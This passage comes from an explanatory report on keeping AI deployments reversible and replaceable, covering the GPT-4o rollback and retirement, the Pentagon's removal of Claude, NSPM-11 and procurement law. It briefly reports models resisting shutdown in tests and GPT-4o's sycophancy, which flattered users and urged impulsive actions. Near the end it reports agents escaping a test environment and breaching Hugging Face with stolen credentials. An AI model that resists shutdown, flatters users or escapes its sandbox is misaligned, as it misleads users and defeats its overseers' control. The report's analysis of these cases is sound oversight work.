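The system stays reversible, in Han and Boyle's sense, as long as at least one authorised stop meets both conditions. The company should therefore test the gate while it can still stop the system by withholding routes. It should also record the assumptions behind each stop and which changes require a new test. The gate needs a new test whenever a communication link is added or dispatch authority is delegated. The paper is a research proposal without experiments, and Han and Boyle concede that the hard part is knowing about a bypass in advance.

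Conventional software can have the same problem. Suppose a benefits agency switches off a tool that flags claims for possible fraud. The payment program may still withhold money from everyone with a flag in the database. To stop the harm, the agency has to control the step that suspends payments.

A model may also fail to cooperate, and some models have acted against shutdown in tests. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct that requires its own models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but plans to have a revised version guide development from 2027. Such training may not always work, so operators also need a way to stop a model that does not depend on its obedience, such as cancelling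 the passwords and permissions it uses to act.

### Why organisations abandon systems

The main studies of abandoned systems cover an earlier generation of technology. Redden, Brand and colleagues did most of the research for *Automating Public Services* (2022) in 2020. They identified 61 automated systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or ruled out, occasionally because the supplier withdrew the product. Governments stopped 31 after putting them into use, nine after a pilot and three during development. The other 18 cases were pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, many on facial recognition.

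Most cases had several causes. The most common was the government's own doubt about whether the system worked, a factor in 31 of the 61 cases. Criticism or protest by civil society contributed to 26, critical media investigations to 24 and legal action to 19. Of the 31 systems already in use, 18 ended because of a government review or a legal challenge.

Redden and colleagues found cases through news reports, public documents and experts, so they probably missed systems that agencies dropped quietly. Missing those systems would exaggerate the role of the press. They also did not compare the cancelled systems with ones that survived, so the counts do not show whether protest or press coverage makes cancellation more likely.

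*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 campaigns against algorithms used by governments and companies, including unsuccessful ones. Owners had abandoned 24 of the algorithms, mostly by choice, and 16 were still in use. Few owners explained why they had abandoned an algorithm, and those that did usually mentioned harm. Johnson and colleagues suspect that pressure from shareholders and financial forecasts also played a part.

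Courts and regulators took much longer, often several years. In Idaho, lawyers for people whose home care had been cut by an algorithm spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts to win a settlement. Publicity sometimes worked quickly. Oregon's human services department decided to drop a child welfare screening tool two weeks after an Associated Press investigation, although the pilot had been running for four years.

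Johnson and colleagues found that owners could drop stand-alone products, such as chatbots, much more easily than systems on which other work depended. When courts ruled against algorithms that allocated care, officials had to rush to create a new process and train human assessors. This supports preparing a fallback early, though the study covered only cases with plenty of public documents, and its comparison is not a statistical test.

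Abandoning a system rarely helped the people it had already harmed. In most cases where the algorithm had been in use, its owner did not reconsider past decisions. As far as Johnson and colleagues could tell, employers did not rescreen rejected CVs, and agencies did not reopen closed child welfare investigations. One exception was the algorithm that set British students' A-level grades. After protests, exam boards withdrew all the grades it had assigned and used teachers' assessments instead. This was possible because teachers could supply a grade for every student.

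A product can also stay in use elsewhere after one customer withdraws it. A month after Los Angeles police stopped using the crime prediction software PredPol, the company behind it changed its name to Geolitica. It had contracts with dozens of other American cities.

### The reversal and retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI reversed an update to its model GPT-4o within days, but needed two attempts to remove the model itself from its chatbot, ChatGPT. The update reached users on 24 and 25 April 2025 and made the model excessively agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company saw that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began to restore the previous version.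 This took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

OpenAI had tested the update first, including with a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and launched the update anyway. The user trial was poorly suited to detecting flattery because it relied on users' approval, and people often approve of being flattered. The update had also trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably made the problem worse.

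OpenAI could restore the old version quickly because it was ready to use. But restoring it did not help anyone who had already acted on the withdrawn model's advice. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company has since promised to block a launch over concerns about a model's behaviour, even when user trials look good.

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and began removing GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, noted that there was no notice period. Users protested, and the next day the chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers. By 12 August all paying users had it again, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. *GPT-4o is back in ChatGPT* reports that he also called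 the abrupt removal of older models a mistake.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for the final time on 13 February 2026. It had announced the removal 15 days earlier, a short time to count as "plenty of notice". In *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day and that newer models let people adjust the chatbot's warmth and style. It said business customers could keep using the model in their custom chatbots until 3 April.

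Other companies' software can still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface until 14 January 2027. OpenAI gave those customers three months' notice. In its policy, it promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. OpenAI gives no reason for the shorter notice in its list of shutdown dates.

The protests show that users' attachment can obstruct a withdrawal even when a newer model is immediately available. The loss was real for users such as one Willison quotes, who relied on GPT-4o for creative work and "emotional nuance" and found that GPT-5 disrupted that work. But attachment is weak evidence that a model is good for its users. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes GPT-4o as known for its people-pleasing style, a milder form of the fault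 that led OpenAI to reverse an update in April 2025.

A company can reasonably retire a model despite such objections, but they are a good reason to do it gradually. The group may also have been larger than the 0.1 per cent figure suggests. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, so 0.1 per cent could mean hundreds of thousands of people.

### Keeping retired models

A developer can retire a model without deleting it. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights (parameters) of every model it releases publicly and every model with significant internal use. The company plans to keep them for at least as long as it exists, so that it can make past models available again.

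Keeping a model available to users is expensive, even though storing its weights is cheap. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says its operating costs rise roughly in line with the number of models it offers. Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process, on 5 January 2026, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic usually shuts old models down entirely, but it kept Opus 3 available, partly because it was popular. It has not promised to do the same for later models.

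Preserved weights could help someone who disputes an old decision, because an investigator could run the case again on the model that handled it. The investigator would also need the rest of the decision record, which the agency has to keep itself. Anthropic's commitment to preserve the weights does not give outsiders a right to use them. Before buying a system, an agency that expects late appeals could ask the supplier to agree to rerun disputed cases on a retired model until the deadline for appeals has passed.

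## Replacing a model or its supplier

An agency may have to replace a model that works well because the supplier retires it, raises the price or falls out with the government. It may also want to replace a model that keeps citing the wrong law. Installing the new model is usually quick. Most of the time and money goes into adapting everything the agency has built around the old one.

### What has to move

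| Part | What the Nevada agency would have to do |
|---|---|
| Connections | Link the case database, the statute search and the letter generator to a different interface |
| Instructions | Rewrite the standing text, since wording that suits one model can produce worse drafts from another |
| Fine-tuning | Repeat any extra training on the agency's own cases, because the adjusted parameters work only in the original model |
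| Stored data | Export drafts and logs, and rebuild any search index that only the old model can read |
| Tests | Run old cases through the new model and set new triggers for stopping it |
| Security approvals | Review the new model and its hosting before it handles claimants' files |
| Contracts | Buy the new service, end the old one and pay for both while they overlap |
| Users' habits | Teach referees the new model's typical mistakes |

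Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* shows that swapping the model is the easy part of a replacement. A source close to Palantir, which supplies data software to the US military, told the magazine that it is "simple to swap out the models". Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher who used to work at the Pentagon, said that staff have to disconnect each integration separately, and that the replacement needs security approval before it touches a classified system. Software changes there can be "excruciating", she said, and even installing Microsoft Office takes months. She also expects staff to over-rely on a new model at first, because they will be checking for the old one's mistakes.

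### A design that makes replacement easier

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes a design that would reduce much of this work. The design is for armed forces, but most of it would suit a benefits office. The paper starts from the ways a supplier can influence a customer's decisions without any authority over them, and even without bad intentions. The supplier can build refusals into the model, change the model in an update, threaten to withdraw it, or withhold information that would explain its behaviour. Staff may also gradually come to expect only what the model does well.

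In Wei and Shu's design, the supplier's model only does the analysis. The customer's own software chooses which model gets each task, checks the output against the customer's rules, sends the output to a person for approval and keeps the log. The customer also decides when to accept a new version of the model and can return to the old one.

The customer's software converts every model's output into a common format. Suppose four programs in Nevada read the tool's drafts. If each program reads the supplier's own format, the agency has to alter all four when it changes supplier. If the agency first converts each draft into a standard record, with fields for the outcome, the statutes and the supporting evidence, it only has to write one new converter.

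Wei and Shu also want critical rules kept outside the model. If Nevada puts a ban on citing repealed statutes in the model's instructions, it has to rewrite and retest that instruction for each new model. A separate program that checks every citation against the current code works with any model. This approach suits rules that software can check, but applying a rule such as "give proper weight to the claimant's own evidence" still depends on the model and the referee.

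A degraded mode is a reduced service for times when the model is unavailable. For example, Nevada's tool might still find the relevant statutes while referees write the rulings themselves. Wei and Shu point out that a system that stops may be safer than one that keeps running unchecked, but it is still brittle if nothing can take over its work.

Another preparation that makes a quick switch possible is a standing test set, a collection of cases with trusted answers that the agency runs through every candidate. Suppose the set contains 400 appeals that referees decided without the tool. The present model gets 368 right and a rival gets 360. In 40 cases only one model is right, the present model in 24 and the rival in 16. Chance could easily produce that split, so the agency has no good evidence that the rival is worse. The agency could not make this comparison if it assembled the cases only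 after its supplier had left.

An agency can also switch faster if a second supplier has already passed the security review and signed a contract. If approval takes four months and testing on live files takes another two, having an approved alternative cuts the switch from six months to two. Giving that supplier a small share of the work keeps the connection working and lets the agency check that the alternative still performs well.

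These measures have drawbacks. A common format can hide a feature that made one model worth buying, and a second supplier expects to be paid for little work. Wei and Shu's argument is also purely conceptual. They keep the internal details of their own method secret and leave it to future research to test how well a system survives a change of supplier. The dispute that prompted their paper is more informative, because the Pentagon had to change suppliers with few of these measures in place.

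### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) explains that Anthropic's model Claude also ran on classified networks inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, which gathers and sorts military intelligence. Until early 2026 Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on those networks. A source familiar with the work told CBS News that Claude's main task was to summarise large numbers of intelligence reports and find patterns in them (*Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*).

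In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave his department 180 days to make its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic would not accept this for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. A senior official told Axios (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026) that those categories had large grey areas and that the Pentagon could not negotiate individual uses with a supplier. The official also conceded that there would have to be "an orderly replacement".

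The Pentagon had no replacement ready for Claude, so it was locked in, at least for a time, to a supplier whose terms it rejected. According to Executive Gov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic's Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm*, Elon Musk's xAI had just agreed to provide its model Grok for classified work, but sources doubted that Grok could do everything Claude did. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT were available only on unclassified systems. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders had become so dependent on Claude that, if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a substitute was available.

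On 27 February Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" to national security, a label the government had previously used for foreign companies such as Huawei. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks.

### Seven months of removal

Hegseth gave the department six months, until 27 August. On 6 March its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, issued a memo allowing 180 days, which moved the deadline to 2 September. She issued a nearly identical memo on 2 April, which restarted the 180 days. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* traces these changes and confirms the final deadline of 29 September. The Air Force did not send its units its own one-page order until 21 May, seven weeks into the final 180 days.

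The March memo covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Only Davies could grant an exemption, and a unit had to show that the work was critical to a national security operation, that "no viable alternative exists", and that it had a plan to reduce the risk. This rule sensibly puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep the old model.

Contractors had the more basic difficulty of finding everything they had to replace. The Air Force's research laboratory told them to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove the products by 1 September. But software companies build on each other's products, and Breaking Defense points out that a user may not know that an application relies on Claude.

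The scope of the ban was also uncertain. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, government lawyers told a court in the spring that the designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system, although the department could forbid this in some other way. A contractor that compared this statement with the laboratory's demand to remove everything could reasonably have been confused about how much work it had to do.

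Some parts of the military moved early. A Marine Corps colonel said on 20 March that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven, according to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that in June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements across classified systems.

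On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that "about 90%" of the work had moved and that Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He did not explain what the percentage measured. If it was a share of systems, the remaining tenth could have included the hardest ones to move. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) summarises a BBC report of 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. According to the BBC, the removal missed its original target of late August because Claude was part of several systems.

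Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, later said on CBS that the change had not hampered operations, but Belfiore (2026), in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, notes that Sankar spoke as a contractor to the military. Michael's assessment deserves similar caution. He said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than both, but those are users' impressions, and nobody has published a comparison of the models on the same intelligence reports.

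The removal took a little over seven months, and the way the military used Claude probably made it easier. Kahn described Claude as closer to a chatbot on top of existing software than to an autonomous agent, and it had no connection to weapons. Replacing a model that ran thousands of automated tasks would have required much more rebuilding. In Maven, Palantir's platform also stood between the model and its users, much as Wei and Shu recommend, but they want the state to own that layer. Because a contractor runs it instead, the Pentagon can now change models more easily than it can change Palantir.

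Michael said that relying on one model was a mistake regardless of the dispute, because that model might have fallen behind its rivals.

### What the courts decided

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the government had designated it under two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin also considered the wider measures. The government had ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products permanently, and had banned defence contractors from any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the record justifying these actions "slim". On 27 August Lin struck the measures down, but she left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier (*The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, in the newsletter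 Popular AI, 2026).

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result on the other designation, upholding it on 25 September by two votes to one. Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the designation reasonable given Anthropic's refusal, and rejected the claim that the government had retaliated against the company for its views. In April the court had refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing military supply during a war, as quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

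Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Neither court required the Pentagon to keep a supplier it no longer wanted. The dispute is about how far the government can go against a supplier beyond ending its contract. This matters to other suppliers too, because a company has much more reason to drop its conditions if it could lose unrelated customers than if it could lose only one contract.

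### NSPM-11

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI for the military, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. Three of its provisions concern replacement.

Agencies had 120 days, until 3 October, to update their purchasing so that they can quickly adopt advanced models "from multiple vendors". They must also ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can disable or degrade a system that personnel depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency head can grant exceptions of up to a year.

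The approval rule protects against unannounced updates, but it could delay repairs. If a supplier found that a model was misreading satellite images, the supplier would need the government's agreement before changing the model. The contract should therefore include a fast route for urgent fixes.

The exceptions suggest that some models are still hard to replace. Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* reports that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's advanced model Claude Mythos and that the memorandum allows for a waiver. The memorandum blames previous administrations for depending on single vendors, although the Pentagon signed its agreement with Anthropic under Trump.

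How much changes will depend on individual contracts. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, told Breaking Defense that she was waiting to see what the termination policy "looks like in a clause". The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* mentions agreements with eight AI companies for classified networks. Eight is a large increase from one, but it does not show how many of the companies could take over a particular task.

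### Freedom from a supplier, or from its limits

Supporters of the government see the removal as returning control to the body accountable for military action, since voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's managers. They also argue that commanders cannot count on a model if its supplier can decide which lawful operations it will support. The appeals court's majority described the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that courts should review claims about national security, but argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty.

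Critics say a check has been lost. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that NSPM-11 gives only "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. Tillipman objects that, under "any lawful use", the government is the first and often the only body to interpret the law at the moment of use. A supplier that disagrees can usually dispute this interpretation only afterwards, and may wait months or years for a result.

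Anthropic had wanted explicit prohibitions that it could enforce itself, but the parts of its contract that OpenAI has disclosed refer to existing laws and Pentagon policies, which the government interprets. After protests by users and employees, OpenAI added that its system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. Tillipman points out that "intentionally" might not cover surveillance that happens as a by-product of another task. OpenAI also keeps technical controls on its own cloud, and these could prevent forbidden uses. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that he expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer the government whatever it wanted.

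Altman's remark shows why the two readings are compatible. A customer that can easily replace its supplier can refuse the supplier's conditions, whether high prices or limits on surveillance. Replaceability gives the deployer power, but it protects the public only if someone else can hold the deployer to account.

Anthropic's limits were unreliable protection because the public had no part in setting them, the company could have changed them, and they covered only its own model. Removing them still took away an obstacle to misuse, and NSPM-11 makes commanders and agency heads, who are inside the organisation that uses the systems, responsible for preventing it. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz), Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, argues that Congress should set the limits. A statute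 would hold the government to the same limits whichever supplier's model it used.

### What it is worth to be ready to leave

An agency can estimate how much it is worth spending each year to be ready to replace its supplier. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each year that it will have to leave its supplier. Leaving would cost 60 million dollars if the agency is unprepared and 15 million if it has an approved alternative, a test set and a rehearsed plan. Preparation saves 45 million whenever the agency has to leave, so its expected value is 0.1 × 45 million, or 4.5 million a year. Preparation is therefore worth buying at 3 million a year, but at 6 million it would need to have other benefits.

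Nobody knows the true probability, but the agency can work out how high it must be to justify the cost of readiness. At 3 million a year, readiness pays for itself if the annual chance of departure is above 3 ÷ 45, or about 6.7 per cent. That is roughly one departure every 15 years, which seems a low threshold in so young an industry. Suppliers replace their own models far more often. OpenAI, for example, will have withdrawn GPT-4o completely less than three years after launching it.

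The estimate also depends on whether the preparation works. If a rehearsal shows that leaving would cost 35 million instead of 15 million, readiness is worth only 2.5 million a year. The agency should base the lower figure on a test rather than on the supplier's assurance that the data is portable.

An agency may also want to switch because a better product has appeared. If the new product would save 40 million over its lifetime but an unprepared agency would have to spend 60 million to switch, the agency rationally stays with the worse product, which is lock-in. A prepared agency could switch for 15 million and gain 25 million. If such a chance arises in one year out of 25, it adds another million a year to the value of readiness. Tran's "retained option value" includes this gain, but a calculation based only on emergencies leaves it out. A prepared agency may also get a better price from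 its present supplier without switching.

These sums don't include the harm to claimants if a disorderly switch delays their payments, so an agency that considers only its own budget will usually prepare too little.

### Rules that require a way out

Some laws and official guidance now require organisations to prepare for replacing a model or supplier. In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to protect themselves against lock-in when they buy AI, in memo M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*. Contracts should cover knowledge transfer, data and model portability, and transparent pricing, and vendors should give notice before they add new AI features. The memo applies to purchases that agencies first advertised from autumn 2025, and to later renewals. It does not cover national security systems, such as the classified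 networks that used Claude, or bind state agencies, such as Nevada's.

Wei and Shu welcome this kind of guidance but doubt that contract terms are enough. If the supplier's model contains the system's main rules, a right to leave does not give the customer those rules in a usable form.

Since 12 September 2025, the EU's Data Act has given customers of cloud and similar hosted services a legal right to switch providers. A provider can require at most two months' notice. It then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. After that, the customer must have at least another 30 days to retrieve its data. Until 12 January 2027 the provider can charge for switching only up to what the switch costs it, and from that date it can charge nothing. It may still impose a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early. In November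 2025 the European Commission proposed lighter duties for customised services under older contracts.

The Data Act helps a customer replace an AI tool mainly by covering stored data, contracts and some of the connections. The customer can take its inputs and outputs but not the provider's trade secrets, so it will probably get back the examples it used for fine-tuning but not the fine-tuned model. The Act doesn't address security approvals or users' habits, which Kahn's account suggests are among the slowest parts of switching.

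Banks face the most demanding rules. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since 17 January 2025, a bank needs an exit strategy for any technology service that supports a critical or important function. It must identify alternatives and write a transition plan, which it must review periodically and test as thoroughly as its size and risks require. Its contract must also require the supplier to keep providing the service during a transition period. The bank that refused the electrician's loan would probably need such a plan if it rented its scoring model from another company.

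The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority says in its supervisory statement on outsourcing, SS2/21, that banks must plan for both an orderly exit and a "stressed exit", which follows the failure of a supplier or a serious breakdown of its service. In a stressed exit, a bank cannot count on the old supplier's help. The Pentagon's departure was hostile but milder than this, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to help with a smooth transition. The Pentagon also had seven months for the transition, which a bankrupt supplier would not have allowed.

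### Whether a second model is a real alternative

A second supplier protects an agency against losing the first, but gives less protection against mistakes, because different models often make the same ones. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time.

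In one study, models from the same company or with the same architecture tended to have more errors in common. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs. The models studied are now old, and today's may differ, but the pattern suggests that an agency choosing the two best models on the market should not assume their errors are independent.

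The agency can check this with its own test set. In the earlier example, the present model gets 32 of the 400 appeals wrong and the rival gets 40 wrong. If their errors were independent, both models would be wrong on about three appeals (8 per cent × 10 per cent × 400), but they are both wrong on 16. Used as a second opinion, the rival would therefore be right in only 16 of the 32 cases where the present model fails, rather than about 29.

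The rival can still take over with similar accuracy if the present supplier disappears. But an agency that switches because its tool treats some claimants unfairly may find that the new tool does much the same. It should test the replacement on the cases that caused the complaints before paying for the move. Shared errors can also hurt people who deal with several organisations. A job applicant wrongly rejected by one company's software is more likely to be rejected by the next company's too, even if it comes from a different supplier.

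Two suppliers can also depend on the same cloud. Suppose each model is unavailable 1 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, both are down together for less than an hour a year. If half of each model's failures come from a data centre that both use, they are down together for about 44 hours a year. The agency should therefore ask each supplier where its model runs, and ask again when it renews the contract, because suppliers change their hosting.

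An open-weight model on the agency's own computers, like the ones in Colorado's trial, avoids the shared cloud but may still make many of the same mistakes as the commercial models. For errors that most models share, the agency's best alternative is a referee who can decide the appeal without a model.

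## The staff, money, powers and protection that challengers need

A log, a right to audit or an exit clause is useful only if someone can use it. The Nevada agency could keep a perfect record of the warehouse worker's appeal, but it would not help the worker if nobody outside the supplier knew how to read it. Broadly, five groups can challenge a large system, and they need different things.

| Challenger | Technical skill | Money | Power to obtain evidence | Protection |
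|---|---|---|---|---|
| The deployer's own staff | Enough to test a supplier's claims | Paid time away from daily casework | Contract terms that open the supplier's records | Against dismissal or a stalled career |
| Regulators | Engineers and statisticians as well as lawyers | A stable budget | Orders for documents, testimony and access to the system | Against removal for political reasons |
| Outside evaluators | Specialists in testing models | Income that continues after a critical report | Access agreed in advance or required by law | Against lawsuits and loss of access |
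| Courts and ombudsmen | Independent experts they can appoint | Enough staff to keep up with cases | Orders to disclose, with penalties for refusal | Security of office |
| Journalists and campaign groups | Data analysts, often from universities | Funds for long investigations and legal costs | Public records laws | Against lawsuits meant to silence them |

A challenger with nearly all of these can still fail. Tran points out that regulators may have strong legal powers but too few qualified staff to use them. Tran also examined national indicators from the OECD, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, and found that they cover resources such as skills and infrastructure but mostly do not measure whether institutions correct their mistakes. Figures on staff and budgets have the same weakness, since a well-funded office may still achieve little.

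### Firms that rely on their suppliers' word

A deployer's staff are usually the first people able to notice a fault, but they may know little about a system that their employer bought. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) reports on a survey that the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority. Systems from outside suppliers made up 53 per cent of the AI that firms rated as highly material to their business, up from 35 per cent in 2024. Only 24 per cent of respondents relied on deep knowledge of their bought-in systems, compared with 77 per cent for systems built in-house. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that 81 per cent of respondents relied on the supplier's assurances and the contract for bought-in systems.

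The rise since 2024 may partly reflect which firms answered the survey. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) notes that 105 of the 196 firms that responded completed the full survey, and that the regulators caution against direct comparison with earlier years. Firms also rated 7 per cent of their systems as highly material, down from 16 per cent, although the number of such systems grew. The large gap in knowledge does not depend on any comparison over time.

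If the bank that refused the electrician rents its scoring model, an officer there may be unable to tell her why the model ignored her second account. The officer can ask the supplier, but the supplier has little reason to volunteer that its product is at fault. Written policies don't solve this. In the full survey, 94 per cent of firms had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring of their systems.

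The UK Treasury has designated four suppliers, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, as critical third parties, and regulators were due to start overseeing them directly in July 2026. This oversight covers resilience, which roughly means whether the service keeps running. It does not cover whether a model hosted on the service counts an applicant's income correctly, and each bank remains responsible for checking what it buys.

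Public agencies could use their contracts to obtain more knowledge, but they rarely do. In the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use*, Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari analyse AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. They classify 77 per cent of the provisions as standard boilerplate, 5.3 per cent as dealing with transparency and 2.4 per cent as dealing with fairness and accountability. These are shares of provisions, not of contracts, and one clear clause giving an agency the supplier's test results would be more useful than ten vague ones. But some of the contracts last a decade or more, so an agency that leaves out such a clause may wait years for another chance to include it.

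States often save effort by adopting a contract that another state has already negotiated. Kim and Kesari warn that this can tie many governments to the same poor terms. But if one skilled team negotiated good terms, every agency that joined would get them too. This may be the cheapest way to help a small agency that can't afford its own AI specialists. Kim and Kesari want states to adopt standard clauses and to require a fact sheet from every AI vendor before awarding or renewing a contract.

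### Regulators' powers and staff

The European Commission's AI Office and the UK's AI Security Institute have almost opposite strengths. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents from companies that supply general-purpose models, test the models itself and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, but these included people working on research funding and industrial policy, so far fewer were available to examine models.

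The AI Security Institute had an annual budget of about £66 million in 2025 and has recruited many technical specialists. But the British government set it up without legal power to make a company hand over a model, so it tests models by agreement. This has given it access to some of the most advanced models before release, but it also means the institute has to stay on reasonable terms with the companies whose products it criticises.

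Other public bodies have much less expertise. The National Audit Office, which audits the UK government, surveyed 87 public bodies in autumn 2023, and 70 per cent described skills as a barrier to adopting AI. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that about half of the digital and data posts the civil service advertised in 2024 went unfilled. Both findings are a little old and concern the skills to use technology. Challenging a supplier's claims requires at least as much skill, and agencies recruit for both kinds of work from the same small pool of applicants.

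### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

A regulator with broad powers to gather evidence can investigate AI companies without waiting for a law about AI. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It opened an investigation of AI companies in the summer of 2026, and in mid-October a spokesperson confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

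*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the FTC's written demands to OpenAI and Anthropic run to 50 pages for each company. They cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. With both marketing and internal documents, investigators can compare what a company told the public about its safeguards with what its staff knew, which an outside evaluator who only queries the model cannot do. If a company refuses to comply, the FTC can ask a federal court to order it to. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively".

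The FTC's powers fit some AI harms better than others. A chatbot company that exaggerates its safeguards could well have deceived its customers. In US law, a practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. The Nevada worker is a harder case, because the worker bought nothing from Google and a state agency made the decision. The FTC also generally keeps the documents companies give it confidential during an investigation, so they don't immediately help others who want to challenge the same company.

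A government can also use strong investigative powers against companies it is in dispute with. Anthropic warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thinks the FTC's focus on the company seems to confirm this. The administration had already tried to exclude Anthropic from federal work. But the FTC has also subpoenaed OpenAI, and its spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received demands for testimony. The documents may reveal real failures whatever the agency's motives. Still, the public has less reason to trust the findings if officials fear dismissal for reaching conclusions the government dislikes. President Trump removed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. Secure terms of office protect officials from such pressure and make their findings more credible.

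### The dismissals at OpenAI

Insiders often know about a problem long before a regulator asks about it, but they also have the most to lose by raising it. A dispute at OpenAI illustrates this. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI asked METR, the non-profit evaluator, to investigate independently, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

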